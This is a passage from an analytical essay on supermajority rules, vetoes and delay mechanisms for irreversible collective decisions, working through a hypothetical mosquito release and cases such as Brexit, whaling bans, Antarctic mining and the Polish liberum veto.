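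Futility is a greater problem when a decision is irreversible, because a safeguard that fails once may have failed for good. If a determined majority has a 10% chance each year of getting round a two-thirds rule, it has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten years. But a supermajority rule is harder to ignore than a bare prohibition, because it gives the losing minority a reason to defend the rule and a place in the assembly from which to do it. James Madison likewise wanted to give officials a personal interest in defending the limits on power, rather than rely on what he called "parchment barriers" alone.

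Precautions can also create risks elsewhere. Having no peacetime army might protect citizens from their own government but expose them to invaders. In 2013 a federal appeals court barred presidents from filling vacancies during breaks within a Senate session, partly to keep them from grabbing power. Vermeule objected that the ruling would leave important offices empty and strengthen the Senate minority that was blocking appointments. The following year the Supreme Court allowed such appointments in longer breaks, generally those of ten days or more, a rule close to one of the alternatives Vermeule had suggested.

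This objection loses some force if the precaution prevents an irreversible harm and causes a reversible one, such as an empty office that a president can fill next year. It keeps all its force if both harms are irreversible. A conquered country may never regain its independence, and the death of a child from malaria during a delay is permanent.

### Making the same risk worse

A precaution can increase the danger it was meant to prevent. Hamilton argued that if Americans rejected the Union for fear of a national army, they would get rival states, each with its own army. Vermeule makes a similar argument about the separation of powers. Checks designed to stop a dictator may block so many necessary reforms that the public welcomes one. He acknowledges that the evidence for this, mostly from Latin America, is contested.

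Vermeule applies the objection directly to supermajorities. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that Congress should have to approve a president's emergency powers by larger and larger supermajorities over time. Vermeule replies that legislators would grant the powers more freely at the start because they would know that stricter votes were coming. If the powers let a president do something irreversible in the first month, the later votes come too late, so the first vote would have to require a large supermajority.

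This objection is just as strong when the decision is irreversible. Suppose a two-thirds rule cuts the chance that the assembly approves an unsafe release from 2% to almost nothing. If frustrated supporters then have a 5% chance of releasing the mosquitoes without permission, the rule has more than doubled the danger. Members might also vote yes more carelessly because they expect a third of their colleagues to stop anything dangerous. Vermeule describes a related effect, in which constitutions that treat every official as a potential crook can drive public-spirited people out of office and leave the crooks.

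### Remedies after the fact

The remaining objection is that precautions are unnecessary when courts can deal with abuses as they occur. In 1819 Chief Justice John Marshall barred states from taxing federal institutions, reasoning that the power to tax involves the power to destroy. A century later Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that the power to tax "is not the power to destroy while this Court sits". In his view, the Court could strike down a ruinous tax, so it did not need to forbid harmless ones.

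An irreversible loss weakens this argument. A court can't recall released mosquitoes or bring back an extinct species the way it can refund a tax. Holmes's approach also requires the complaining side to prove that harm has occurred, and by then it may be too late to help. The threat of punishment can still deter people in advance, as Vermeule notes, but only if they expect to be around to face it and to have something left to lose. That deterrent may fail for existential risks, because a catastrophe might leave no court, plaintiff or defendant.

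Vermeule gives an example of the problem. According to Plutarch, the Roman consul Publicola allowed anyone to kill a would-be tyrant without trial, provided that the killer later produced proof of the crime. The ordinary remedy was a trial, but a tyrant who succeeded would be too powerful to put on trial. The law was a precaution against one irreversible loss, but it created the risk of another, because someone could kill an innocent man by mistake.

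Vermeule objects only to counting the risks on one side, and accepts that an even-handed comparison might favour a precaution. He applies the same objection to arguments from human error. If someone defended a supermajority by arguing that voters are too optimistic about new technology, he would ask whether voters are also too optimistic about what will happen if they leave things alone.

*A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of Vermeule's book in the University of Chicago Law Review, argues that he never clearly defines the risks or says how much weight each should get. The reviewer worries that the neutral-sounding language of risk can hide a bias, and suspects one in Vermeule's relaxed attitude to presidential power. If the growth of that power is an existential threat to the constitutional system, balancing it against empty offices hardly seems optimal. The reviewer also thinks that constitutional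 structure expresses values, such as ordered liberty, that lose something when Vermeule translates them into risks.

The complaint about weights is fair, but it also applies to supermajority rules, because nobody can justify a two-thirds threshold without comparing the two kinds of mistake. An assembly that fixes its threshold in advance makes this comparison before its members know what they will want from the next vote, while one that weighs each case as it comes makes it when members are already arguing over the outcome. This favours a fixed rule for irreversible decisions, since nobody can correct a biased judgment afterwards, but it favours a high threshold only if the danger lies mainly in acting.

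### A preference for things as they are

Even without a special voting rule, the default has an advantage. In one of the experiments in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), students imagined that they had inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and chose among shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a riskier one, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some read that the inheritance was in cash. Others read that much of it was already in one of these investments and that moving it would cost very little in tax or commission.

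Across Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, the same option was more popular when it was described as the existing state of affairs, and this advantage grew with the number of alternatives. They found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, where long-standing Harvard employees were less likely than new ones to choose newly available health plans. Some of this is reasonable, because changing plans takes effort and keeping a familiar doctor has value. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also point to less rational causes, including a greater sensitivity to losses than to gains and a wish to justify past choices.

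A supermajority rule adds a second advantage to this one. Suppose that, in a body of 100 members, one in ten of those who would support a release on its merits votes no out of attachment to the present. A release that 70 members would support on its merits then gets 63 votes and fails under a two-thirds rule. To pass, it would need 75 such supporters.

Voters can also favour the default without being biased. Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991) gives an example with 100 voters, in which a reform would give 51 people $5 each and cost the other 49 $1 each, for a net gain of $206. If everyone knew who would win, it would pass by 51 votes to 49. But suppose 49 of the winners know who they are, and the other 51 voters know only that two of them will win and 49 will lose. Each of the 51 expects to lose $(49 − 10)/51, or about 76 cents, so they all vote no and the reform fails by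 51 votes to 49.

Fernandez and Rodrik add that voters who reject a reform that would have helped most of them don't discover their mistake, because the reform never happens. If they adopt one that turns out to hurt most of them, they find out and can repeal it, so over time bad reforms disappear while good ones stay blocked.

This asymmetry vanishes when a reform is irreversible. If every gain and loss in the example is reversed, 49 people know they will lose $5. Of the other 51, two will lose $5 and 49 will gain $1. Each of the 51 expects to gain 76 cents, so the reform passes by 51 to 49, with a total loss of $206. Afterwards 51 people want to repeal it and can't. A two-thirds rule would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the beneficial reform in the original example, even if everyone had known who would win.

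### The reversal tests

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord proposed two tests to help people tell whether they have a good reason for preferring the default or are merely used to it. The article is mainly about whether to raise human intelligence.

The first test is for someone who thinks that increasing some quantity, such as human intelligence, would be bad. If they think that reducing it would also be bad, they must believe that the present level is the best one, or close to it, and Bostrom and Ord ask them to explain why. It would be a remarkable coincidence if people happened to have exactly the right amount of intelligence. Someone who can't explain it has grounds to suspect a status-quo bias.

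The test allows for good reasons to keep the current level. Evolution may already have tuned the quantity to its surroundings, as it has with body temperature. The disruption of changing may outweigh the benefit of the new level, just as it can be sensible to keep driving on the left even if the right would have been equally good. A large change may be risky in either direction. Bostrom and Ord also discuss the moral argument that people may owe more to those who exist now than to those a change would bring into existence.

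For the mosquitoes, the quantity could be the number of people who catch malaria. Members who oppose a release to reduce it would not want to increase it either, so they can't be defending the present number for its own sake. Their best reply is that a release could harm the ecosystem. That reply is serious when nobody can reverse the damage, but uncertainty alone is not enough to support it, because the effects could also turn out better than expected. They need some reason to think that the bad surprises would be larger or more likely than the good ones.

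The double reversal test makes the replies about cost and risk harder to use. In Bostrom and Ord's illustration, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors can offset it with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Most people would want the treatment. Later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add fresh poison to prevent that. Someone who wants the treatment and is happy with the later rise has a strong reason to want the treatment even if there had been no poison.

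The same steps work for the assembly. Suppose malaria kills 1,000 people a year, a warm decade is about to raise that to 2,000, and a release would bring it back to 1,000. Members who would approve the release accept its ecological risk to save 1,000 lives a year. When the decade ended, deaths would fall to zero, and no member would want to bring malaria back. A release today would also save 1,000 lives a year at the same risk. Members who would approve it in the warm decade but refuse it now seem to accept the present number of deaths because it is the present number.

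Irreversibility complicates the second step. By the end of the decade, the members would know whether the mosquitoes had damaged the ecosystem. Their willingness to keep mosquitoes that have proved harmless doesn't mean they should release mosquitoes that may not be. A fair test therefore has to suppose that the decade ends before they know. Members can also pass the test by waiting for a trial, as long as they would wait for it in the warm decade too, since each year of delay means 1,000 more deaths in both cases.

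A similar test can check the reasons for a voting rule. Suppose the modified mosquitoes had lived in the country for a century, and the assembly had to decide whether to eradicate them for good. Eradication would be as irreversible as release, so anyone who wants a two-thirds threshold for release because it is irreversible should want the same threshold for eradication. If they don't, they must have another reason. Likewise, anyone who thinks 60% and 75% would both be worse than two-thirds should be able to explain why the best threshold happens to be the traditional one.

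### When refusing is irreversible too

For the single official, waiting a year for trial results was worth 3,000 lives on average, against 2,000 for releasing the mosquitoes at once. Suppose there is a probability *w* that during the year the malaria parasite spreads so widely that no release could eliminate it. Waiting is then worth 3,000(1 − *w*) lives, and the official should release at once if *w* is above one-third. If the wider spread would also cause 3,000 more deaths that an immediate release would prevent, waiting is worth 3,000 − 6,000*w* lives, and the threshold falls to one-sixth.

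If refusing would certainly close the option, waiting has no option value, because either vote is final. A two-thirds rule would not give the assembly more time. Its only effect would be that, when between 51 and 66 members want to act, the assembly would risk the irreversible loss from refusing instead of the one from acting.

The same point follows from the formula for the best lead in votes when members share a goal but disagree about the evidence. In the earlier example, the assembly has 101 independent members, each right 60% of the time, and the odds that the mosquitoes are safe are even before the vote.

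| Lives lost if an unsafe release goes ahead | Lives lost if the assembly refuses a safe one | Yes votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 51 |
| 400,000 | 4,000 | 57 |
| 4,000 | 400,000 | 45 |

All of these deaths are irreversible. In the first row they cancel out, and a simple majority is best. The threshold rises in the second row because an unsafe release would kill a hundred times as many people as a mistaken refusal.

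Anyone who wants a higher bar for approval in a case like this therefore needs a reason besides irreversibility. One possible reason is that approval risks extinction, while refusal risks a terrible loss from which people could eventually recover. Others are that an unsafe release is more likely than a safe one, that members are known to lean towards approval, or that the harm from approving would fall on a minority that gets none of the benefit. The danger of repeated votes is not a reason here, because there will be only one vote if refusal is also final.

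In the third row, the same reasoning favours the side that says yes. A threshold of 45 looks odd, because 45 members could approve the release while 56 voted against it. The assembly could get the same result by making release the default and requiring 57 votes to stop it. The choice of default can therefore have the same effect as a supermajority rule, which gives people a reason to fight over it. In the case of advanced AI, people dispute whether the default is to keep building or to stop.

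## What have supermajorities and vetoes done in practice?

Governments and voters have made hard-to-undo decisions under rules ranging from a simple majority to a veto for every member. These decisions can't be rerun under another rule, but the vote counts often show whether a different threshold would have changed the result. In several cases, the choice of default mattered as much as the threshold.

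### Leaving a union

On 23 June 2016, 17.4 million people in Britain voted to leave the European Union and 16.1 million voted to stay. Leave won with 51.9% of the votes, or about 37% of the electorate. Under a 55% threshold, Britain would have stayed. The referendum was legally advisory, but the government had promised to follow a simple majority, and Britain left in January 2020.

A narrow majority of voters was enough for Britain to leave the EU. Britain can apply to rejoin, so leaving is not strictly irreversible, but any one of the 27 member governments could block its return.

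Polls taken since Britain left the EU have mostly found more people calling the decision wrong than right. This fits Rogoff's complaint about short-lived majorities, but it does not prove that leaving was a mistake, because people may be judging how the government handled the exit. A 60% rule would also have kept Britain in the EU even though most of those who voted wanted to leave.

Few people are impartial about a voting threshold once they know which side it would help. Before the 2016 Brexit referendum, a Leave supporter who expected to lose started a petition for a second vote if the winning side got less than 60% on a turnout below 75%. The result met both conditions, but Leave had won. More than four million people then signed it, most of them presumably Remain supporters.

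Before the campaign for its 2006 referendum on leaving its union with Serbia, Montenegro set the threshold for independence. According to OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Montenegro Referendum on State-Status* (2006), the final report of an international observation mission, independence required at least half of registered voters to take part and 55% of valid votes to be in favour. Both camps accepted these terms after talks led by an EU envoy. Independence won by 230,711 votes to 184,954, or 55.5%. If 2,096 of its supporters had voted no instead, it would have failed despite a lead of more than 41,000 votes.

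The observers thought the 55% requirement had discouraged a boycott because it gave opponents a real chance of winning. If all the no voters had stayed at home, turnout would have been about 48%, and independence would have failed under the turnout requirement.

The higher bar also changed what the two sides argued about afterwards. Unionist parties filed some 210 complaints, mostly about voters they said lived abroad and were ineligible. A few thousand doubtful registrations could have changed the result under the 55% rule, though not under a simple majority, where the lead was 45,757 votes. The referendum commission rejected the complaints on its chairman's casting vote, and unionist members of parliament stayed away from the session that declared independence. RFE/RL's *Complete Vote Count Confirms Montenegro Independence* (2006) reports that unionists demanded a recount but that Serbia's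 president accepted the result.

Montenegro would have become independent under either rule, so its referendum is not evidence that a supermajority leads to better decisions. It does suggest that opponents will take part under a higher threshold if they helped to choose it. A yes vote of 53% would have been a harder test, because independence would have failed despite majority support, and nobody knows how its supporters would have reacted.

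### Whales

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits for its member governments. According to its *Press Release* (2011), creating a whale sanctuary means amending the rules attached to the commission's treaty, which requires yes votes from three-quarters of the members voting yes or no. The same threshold applies to starting or ending a ban on hunting.

In 1980 the commission voted on a ban on killing sperm whales. NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt* gives the result as 14 in favour, six against and four abstentions. The ban failed because it won only 70% of the votes cast and needed 75%. Canada was the only country without a whaling industry to vote against it, and the ban would have passed 15 to five with Canada's support.

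Hunting was the default, so the supermajority rule made it harder to prevent an irreversible loss, as in the example of the pesticide that may be wiping out a species of bee.

Two years later the commission adopted a moratorium on all commercial whaling by 25 votes to seven, as Reuters reported. With 32 votes cast, it needed 24 to pass. From then on the default was no whaling, and lifting the moratorium required the same three-quarters majority.

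The rule has made less difference than one might expect. In 2005, members rejected a proposal to lift the ban by 29 votes to 23, according to CBS News' *Commercial Whaling Ban Upheld*. In 2018 they rejected another by 41 to 27, as the campaign group Earth Island Institute reported. Both would have failed even under a simple majority. The closest vote came in 2006, when members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal force, and lifting the ban would have taken 49 of the 65 votes cast. If a simple majority had been enough to lift the moratorium, members might well have ended it that year.

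Governments that disliked the ban could avoid it in other ways. A member that objects to a commission decision within 90 days is exempt from it, as Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* explains. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* lists Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway and Peru among those that objected in 1982, though Peru soon withdrew its objection. Norway still hunts under its objection. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined about a decade later with a reservation that lets it hunt. Japan used an exemption for scientific research until it left the commission in 2019, and now hunts commercially in its own waters, according to the campaign group EIA.

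In a later report, EIA (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by these three countries since 1986. It also credits the moratorium with preventing the extinction of several species. Both can be true, since a ban may still greatly reduce hunting even if a few countries evade it. But it is hard to say how much of the recovery is due to the moratorium, partly because demand for whale meat has also fallen. The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026) describes some 50,000 humpbacks migrating to Antarctic waters, but the commission had already banned humpback hunting in the 1960s.

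The three-quarters rule still blocks new protection. Brazil and its allies have sought a South Atlantic whale sanctuary since 2001 (Correio do Brasil, *Fracassa proposta para criação de santuário de baleias no Atlântico Sul*, 2026). The proposal failed by a single vote in 2024, according to *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026* (Kämmerer, 2026). It failed again in 2026, at a meeting where supporters of whaling also gave up on a resolution that might have reopened commercial hunting (Kessler, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026).

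A rule designed to prevent extinction would let a simple majority stop the hunting of a species but require three-quarters to agree before it resumed. The rule would also need to address the opt-outs, although the whaling countries might never have joined without them.

### Antarctica

The power of a single country to block an agreement helped create the ban on mining in Antarctica. In 1988 governments agreed a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls. It could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim in Antarctica joined. Australia refused in 1989, France took the same position, and the convention never came into force. The two countries then campaigned for a complete ban, which governments adopted in 1991 as part of the Madrid Protocol, an agreement on protecting the Antarctic environment.

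Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the idea of a "50-year ban" a common misconception. The ban has no end date, but the procedure for changing it becomes less strict in 2048:

| | Until 2048 | From 2048, at a review conference |
|---|---|---|
| To adopt a change | Every consultative party | A majority of all parties, including three-quarters of the 1991 consultative parties |
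| To bring it into force | Every consultative party | Three-quarters of the consultative parties, including all those from 1991 |

The consultative parties are the countries that take part in governing Antarctica. There were 26 in 1991, so 20 of them would have to support a change at the conference. Any change that lifted the ban would also have to include a binding system for deciding whether mining was acceptable.

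After 2048, each of the 26 countries can still veto a change to the ban, because all of them must ratify it. But under Article 25 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, if a change adopted at the conference has not come into force within three years, any party may give notice and leave the protocol two years later. A country that refuses to ratify can therefore block the change, but it cannot stop others from leaving. Five years after a successful vote, those that leave could be free of both the ban and the controls that were supposed to replace it. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, has warned that the ban is not immune to pressure or even expiry.

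Nobody has mined there so far. That is weak evidence that the voting rule works, since mining under kilometres of ice would have been extremely expensive anyway. The rule will be properly tested if a valuable deposit becomes cheap enough to reach.

Consensus has had the opposite effect in the surrounding ocean. A separate commission of 26 countries and the EU manages fishing there and committed in 2009 to creating a network of marine reserves. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, reports that it has created only two and that in November 2026 its talks failed for the tenth year in a row. Walters (2026), in *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, describes a decade in which China and Russia blocked new reserves. Because one government can block a change to the default, a veto preserves the ban on mining on land, at least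 until 2048, but prevents new limits on fishing at sea.

### Nuclear waste

Burying nuclear waste puts one place at risk for the benefit of many others, and the waste stays dangerous for far longer than any government has lasted. The United States, Sweden and Finland all gave the host community a formal say, but with different powers.

In the United States, a 1982 law let a governor object to a nuclear waste repository planned for their state. The objection would stop the project unless both houses of Congress overrode it within a set period. In 2002 President George W. Bush approved a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the state's governor objected. The House of Representatives voted 306 to 117 to override him, and the Senate also overrode him after a procedural vote of 60 to 39. If the override had required two-thirds of each house, as overriding a presidential veto does, it would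 have failed in the Senate.

Congress won the vote, but the repository was not built. Nevada kept fighting in the courts and in Washington, where one of its senators, Harry Reid, became majority leader. In 2010 the Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application, and Congress soon stopped funding the project. The waste remained at reactor sites around the country.

In Sweden, the government normally needs the municipal council's agreement to approve a nuclear waste repository, although the law allows a narrow exception for facilities of great national importance. The company responsible for the waste, SKB, first looked for sites in the north. It withdrew from Storuman after 71% of voters there voted no in a 1995 referendum, and from Malå after 54% did so in 1997. Two municipalities that already had nuclear plants, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, then competed to host the repository.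 In 2009 the industry promised them up to two billion kronor of local investment, with three-quarters going to the one not chosen. Östhammar won, its council approved the plan by 38 votes to seven in 2020, and the government gave permission in 2022.

Finnish law gives a municipality an absolute veto over hosting a nuclear waste repository. The council of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear plant, agreed to host one in 2000 by 20 votes to seven. Parliament approved the plan the following year by 159 to three, and the repository has since been built beside the plant.

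These cases suggest that communities with a veto will not necessarily use it. SKB could not count on anyone overruling a town, so it had to find a willing one and had reason to leave unwilling ones alone. This resembles the bargaining that Buchanan and Tullock expected under unanimity. Other communities could still bid despite Eurajoki's veto, so Eurajoki lost much of its power to hold out for an extreme price.

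Nevada might not have agreed even if Congress had let it refuse. Östhammar and Eurajoki had lived with nuclear power for decades and depended on it for jobs, whereas Nevada had no reactors, and Nevadans had bitter memories of nuclear weapons tests. Congress had also dropped the other candidate sites in 1987, so a Nevadan veto would have left none. It is also odd to entrust a risk that lasts 100,000 years to a town council, since nearly everyone exposed to it has yet to be born.

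### Editing the human germline

Some conditions resemble a supermajority requirement but don't set a number. In December 2015, scientists at an international summit in Washington discussed making heritable changes to the DNA of human embryos. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed with clinical use until the safety problems had been solved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

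They did not say whose consensus they meant, how to measure it, or who would declare it. Françoise Baylis, a philosopher on the organising committee, took consensus to mean a process of working towards agreement rather than a count of votes. In 2019 Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, who wanted a temporary worldwide moratorium, wrote that consensus meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority, and that national authorities would have to judge whether it existed. On that reading, a government could declare a consensus whenever it wished to proceed.

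By then, others had weakened the condition. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight. It asked for continuing public participation but did not require consensus. In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. The summit's organisers condemned his actions but said it was time to define a responsible path towards trials, and they left out the consensus condition. In 2020 an international commission called for extensive public dialogue before any country decided to allow heritable editing. The organisers of a third summit, held in London in 2023, said that heritable editing remained unacceptable for now and that public debate was important.

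Dialogue is a much weaker condition than consensus, because people can talk and still disagree. The organisers of the later summits may have had good reasons for the change, but the original condition disappeared within three years without anyone having to vote to repeal it. He Jiankui's experiment also shows that a declaration among scientists could not stop one researcher. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, which may deter others but could not undo the edits.

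### The liberum veto

The best-known failure of unanimity comes from the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth. From 1652, a single deputy could use the liberum veto to end a session of the parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything the session had passed. Of about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, roughly a third passed no legislation, mostly because of the veto. Under King Augustus III, who reigned for 30 years, only one Sejm passed any laws.

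Nobles saw the veto as protection against royal tyranny, but magnates and foreign governments could bribe a deputy to stop the Sejm from raising taxes or enlarging the army. Russia and Prussia promised each other in 1764 to keep the veto, which suggests they did not see it as an obstacle to their plans. By 1795 they and Austria had divided the whole country, and Poland did not regain independence until 1918.

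The veto had stopped reforms for a century, but it did not protect Poland from the irreversible decision to partition it. A Sejm could suspend the veto by meeting as a confederation, which decided by majority. The Sejm that approved the first partition in 1773 met in this form so that no deputy could block it.

Historians disagree about how far the veto caused Poland's collapse. Powerful nobles would have resisted a stronger state under any voting rule, and Poland had three aggressive neighbours. A reform in 1791 abolished the veto, and Russia invaded the next year. Still, the case is a strong warning against assuming that blocking a decision is safe, because each veto preserved the status quo for a while but together they made it easier for Poland's neighbours to destroy it.

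### The Security Council

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members can veto it unless it concerns procedure. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, 11 members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion and three abstained, but Russia vetoed it. A week later the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, passed a similar resolution by 141 votes to five, but it cannot order anyone to comply.

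The Security Council veto does not prevent a permanent member from doing something irreversible. Russia did not need the Council's approval to invade Ukraine, so when it vetoed a resolution, the invasion continued without a response from the Council. A veto can prevent a dangerous step only if that step needs the voting body's approval.

Supporters argue that without the veto, the Council could order military action against a nuclear power and might start a world war. They also argue that powerful countries might leave an organisation that could outvote them, as Japan left the whaling commission. No permanent member has left the UN, but Germany, Japan and Italy all left the League of Nations even though its council also generally required unanimity, so a veto was not enough to keep them in. Nuclear weapons could explain much of the peace between the great powers, so the UN veto's contribution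 to it is unknown.

### Harms and benefits that nobody sees

The votes below are those in which the threshold or veto can be compared directly with a simple majority.

| Vote | Rule | Count | Result | Same votes under a simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm whale ban, 1980 | Three-quarters | 14 to 6 | Failed | Passes |
| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | Three-quarters | 25 to 7 | Passed | Passes |
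| Montenegro, 2006 | 55% | 55.5% | Passed | Passes |
| Lifting the whaling ban, 2018 | Three-quarters | 27 to 41 | Failed | Fails |
| Resolution on Ukraine, 2022 | Nine of 15 and no veto | 11 to 1 | Failed | Passes |

The stricter rule changed the result twice, and both times it blocked an attempt to prevent harm. Anyone who took this table as a fair sample would conclude that supermajorities and vetoes are useless against irreversible losses.

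But it isn't a fair sample, because governments rarely propose what they know will fail, so the harmful steps that a high threshold deters never come to a vote. No government has formally asked the other Antarctic powers to lift the mining ban, and any that wanted to would know that a single opponent could stop it. The absence of mines there may mean that the rule has prevented a disaster, but there would also be no mines if nobody had wanted to dig.

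Benefits that a rule blocked are just as hard to see. If the South Atlantic sanctuary would have saved a population of whales, nobody can count them. The same is true of the good reforms that stay blocked in Fernandez and Rodrik's example.

People would also vote differently under a different rule. If a simple majority had been enough to pass the sperm whale ban in 1980, Canada might have voted for it, or more countries might have joined Canada in voting against it. In Montenegro, the 55% rule probably brought opponents to the polls. The last column of the table is therefore only a rough guide.

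### Do thresholds predict constitutional change?

Comparing many countries avoids some of the problems with individual cases, and constitutions provide the best data. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2014) found that amendment culture is a better predictor than the amendment rule of how often a constitution changes. Amendment culture is their term for a shared attitude to whether amending is desirable, which they measure by how often the country amended its previous constitution.

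*The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* cites research that places the German and Japanese constitutions among the hardest to amend. Germany has amended its constitution more than 60 times since 1949, while Japan did not amend its 1947 constitution in its first 75 years. Both countries require a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature, but Japan also requires a referendum, so culture may not entirely explain the difference.

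A low past amendment rate, which Ginsburg and Melton treat as a sign of a rigid amendment culture, may instead reflect a strict past rule, because countries often keep the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution. The United States is an extreme case. It counts as having a rigid culture because it never amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But amending the Articles required the consent of all 13 states, and an amendment to let Congress collect import duties failed in 1782 because Rhode Island alone held out.

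The finding is also about how often constitutions change, not whether the changes were good or could be undone. Most amendments can be repealed, and a country that amends often may still never take an irreversible step. A three-quarters threshold can decide a particular vote, as it did when the sperm whale ban failed with 70%. But it is reasonable to infer that the same threshold can be a serious obstacle in one country and a formality in another, depending on whether parties are used to making deals with each other to reach it.

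Strict rules can also lead people to bypass them. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 were supposed to propose changes to the Articles, and any change needed every state's consent. Instead, they wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had agreed. Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates, did not ratify until 1790, more than a year after the new government started work.

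## Can a decision be slowed without letting a minority stop it?

People who fear an irreversible step often need time more than a veto. In the mosquito case, waiting a year for the trials was worth 1,000 more lives than releasing at once, but refusing for good would have saved nobody. A two-thirds rule lets opponents keep refusing after the results are in. Several writers have therefore looked for rules that make a majority wait or vote again before letting it decide.

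### A third of the legislature can demand a delay

People who are not yet born can't vote on laws that will shape their lives. To protect them, *Constitutional Experiments* (Ekeli 2009) proposes letting any one-third of legislators postpone the final vote on a bill until after the next election, or send the bill to a referendum between one and two years later. Both are submajority rules, because a minority can use them even if the majority objects. A simple majority of legislators or voters still makes the final decision.

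To delay a bill, the minority must first make a prima facie case, one that is convincing on its face, that the bill could seriously harm future generations. The burden of proof then passes to legislators who reject that case. A group of them, perhaps 10% of the legislature, can ask a constitutional court to refuse the delay, and the court may do so if it finds the minority's case unconvincing.

In the mosquito assembly, any 34 of the 40 opponents could demand a delay. They might point to another introduced insect that wiped out native species. The 60 supporters would have to persuade the court that the comparison fails, or wait for the election. After that, 51 votes would be enough for a release.

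Ekeli expects delay to give legislators and voters time to gather information and think of alternatives, such as a trial on an island. He also expects it to change which bills reach a vote, because a majority that wants to avoid a long wait has a reason to write bills the minority can accept. Even politicians who only pretend to care about posterity may help, since they have to defend their position in public and may later find it hard to abandon.

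### Abuse, proof and disagreement

The first objection is that opponents of a bill may invoke future generations just to defeat it. Ekeli admits that it is hard to predict how often this would happen. He replies that a minority with no real evidence would struggle to make a prima facie case, that voters could punish obstruction, and that even an abusive delay might produce a useful debate. In *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, Ekeli (2016) adds that the court could reject a demand it suspects is strategic.

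The point about debate is weak, because a debate is worth having only if it justifies what is lost by waiting. The court offers better protection, but it would struggle to choose a standard of evidence. Almost any new technology could conceivably harm future generations, so a court that accepted plausible scenarios would hardly limit the minority. If it demanded strong evidence instead, it would end up deciding the scientific question on which the legislators disagree.

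Others may think it unfair to make the majority disprove a danger. Ekeli favours the minority because the legislature is deciding for people who can't speak for themselves, and at least a third of its members sincerely fear for those people's vital needs. He doesn't claim that the minority knows better, and he notes that some supporters of the bill may agree about the danger and vote for it anyway. This is a good defence of a delay, but a much poorer one of a veto, because under a delay a majority that fails to persuade the court can still pass its bill later.

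The third objection is that legislators disagree about what is good for future generations. A majority might want more nuclear power to protect them from climate change, while a minority thinks nuclear power is the greater threat. Ekeli replies that his rules leave this debate open and that hearing more views should improve the decision. That may be true, but emissions continue during the delay. The rules let opponents delay a bill but give no power to hurry it to a minority that thinks future people urgently need it.

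Ekeli acknowledges that nobody can use the proposed powers if short-sighted members permanently hold more than two-thirds of the seats. The powers also apply only to bills, so if existing law already lets a ministry license the mosquitoes, the minority has no bill to delay.

### Finland's postponement rule

*Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of submajority rules as untested. But Finland had something close to it for most of the twentieth century, without the court or the test of harm to posterity. According to *From Qualified Majority to Simple Majority* (Mattila, 1997), 67 of the 200 members of parliament could postpone an ordinary bill, which then became law only if parliament later passed it again unchanged. Until 1987, an election had to come between the two votes.

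Members postponed an average of only 1.5 bills a year between 1917 and 1986, but the threat of delay mattered more than the delays. A government needed about two-thirds of the votes to be sure of passing a bill on time, so it negotiated every controversial bill with the opposition. If the talks failed, it usually withdrew the bill or never introduced it. Mattila concludes that a united opposition could in practice veto all government legislation.

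The bargaining that Ekeli counts as an advantage had turned a power to delay into something close to a two-thirds rule. How far this happens depends on how much the majority loses by waiting. Finnish governments had to bargain hardest over economic measures that were needed promptly. A mosquito release that would save lives for decades could withstand a two-year delay much better than an emergency budget could.

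The creators of the Finnish rule wanted protection against a socialist takeover, but in the early 1990s left-wing parties used it to block welfare cuts. Parliament abolished the rule in 1992, except to protect basic rights to social assistance. A test of harm to future generations might have limited such uses, though the parties could probably have argued that welfare cuts met it.

### Denmark's referendums

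Denmark lets one-third of its parliament call a referendum on many kinds of bill. International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level* quotes the constitutional clause, which gives members three weekdays after a bill's final passage to make the request. The bill fails only if a majority of those voting reject it and the no voters make up at least 30% of the electorate.

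The opposition used this power in 1963 against four laws on land, and voters rejected all of them, including one to protect nature. As in Finland, the power is rarely used, which may be because governments change their bills to avoid a fight. The Danish vote also comes within weeks, which is long enough for a campaign but not for a field trial. Ekeli's one-year minimum is better suited to questions that depend on new evidence.

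In an emergency, a Danish bill can take effect at once, with the referendum held afterwards. That is reasonable for a law that voters can cancel, but a referendum on releasing mosquitoes would be pointless once they had been released. The constitution also lets one-third of members delay a bill until after an election, but only if it concerns the expropriation of property. Ekeli wants roughly the same protection for future generations.

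### Guardians for future generations

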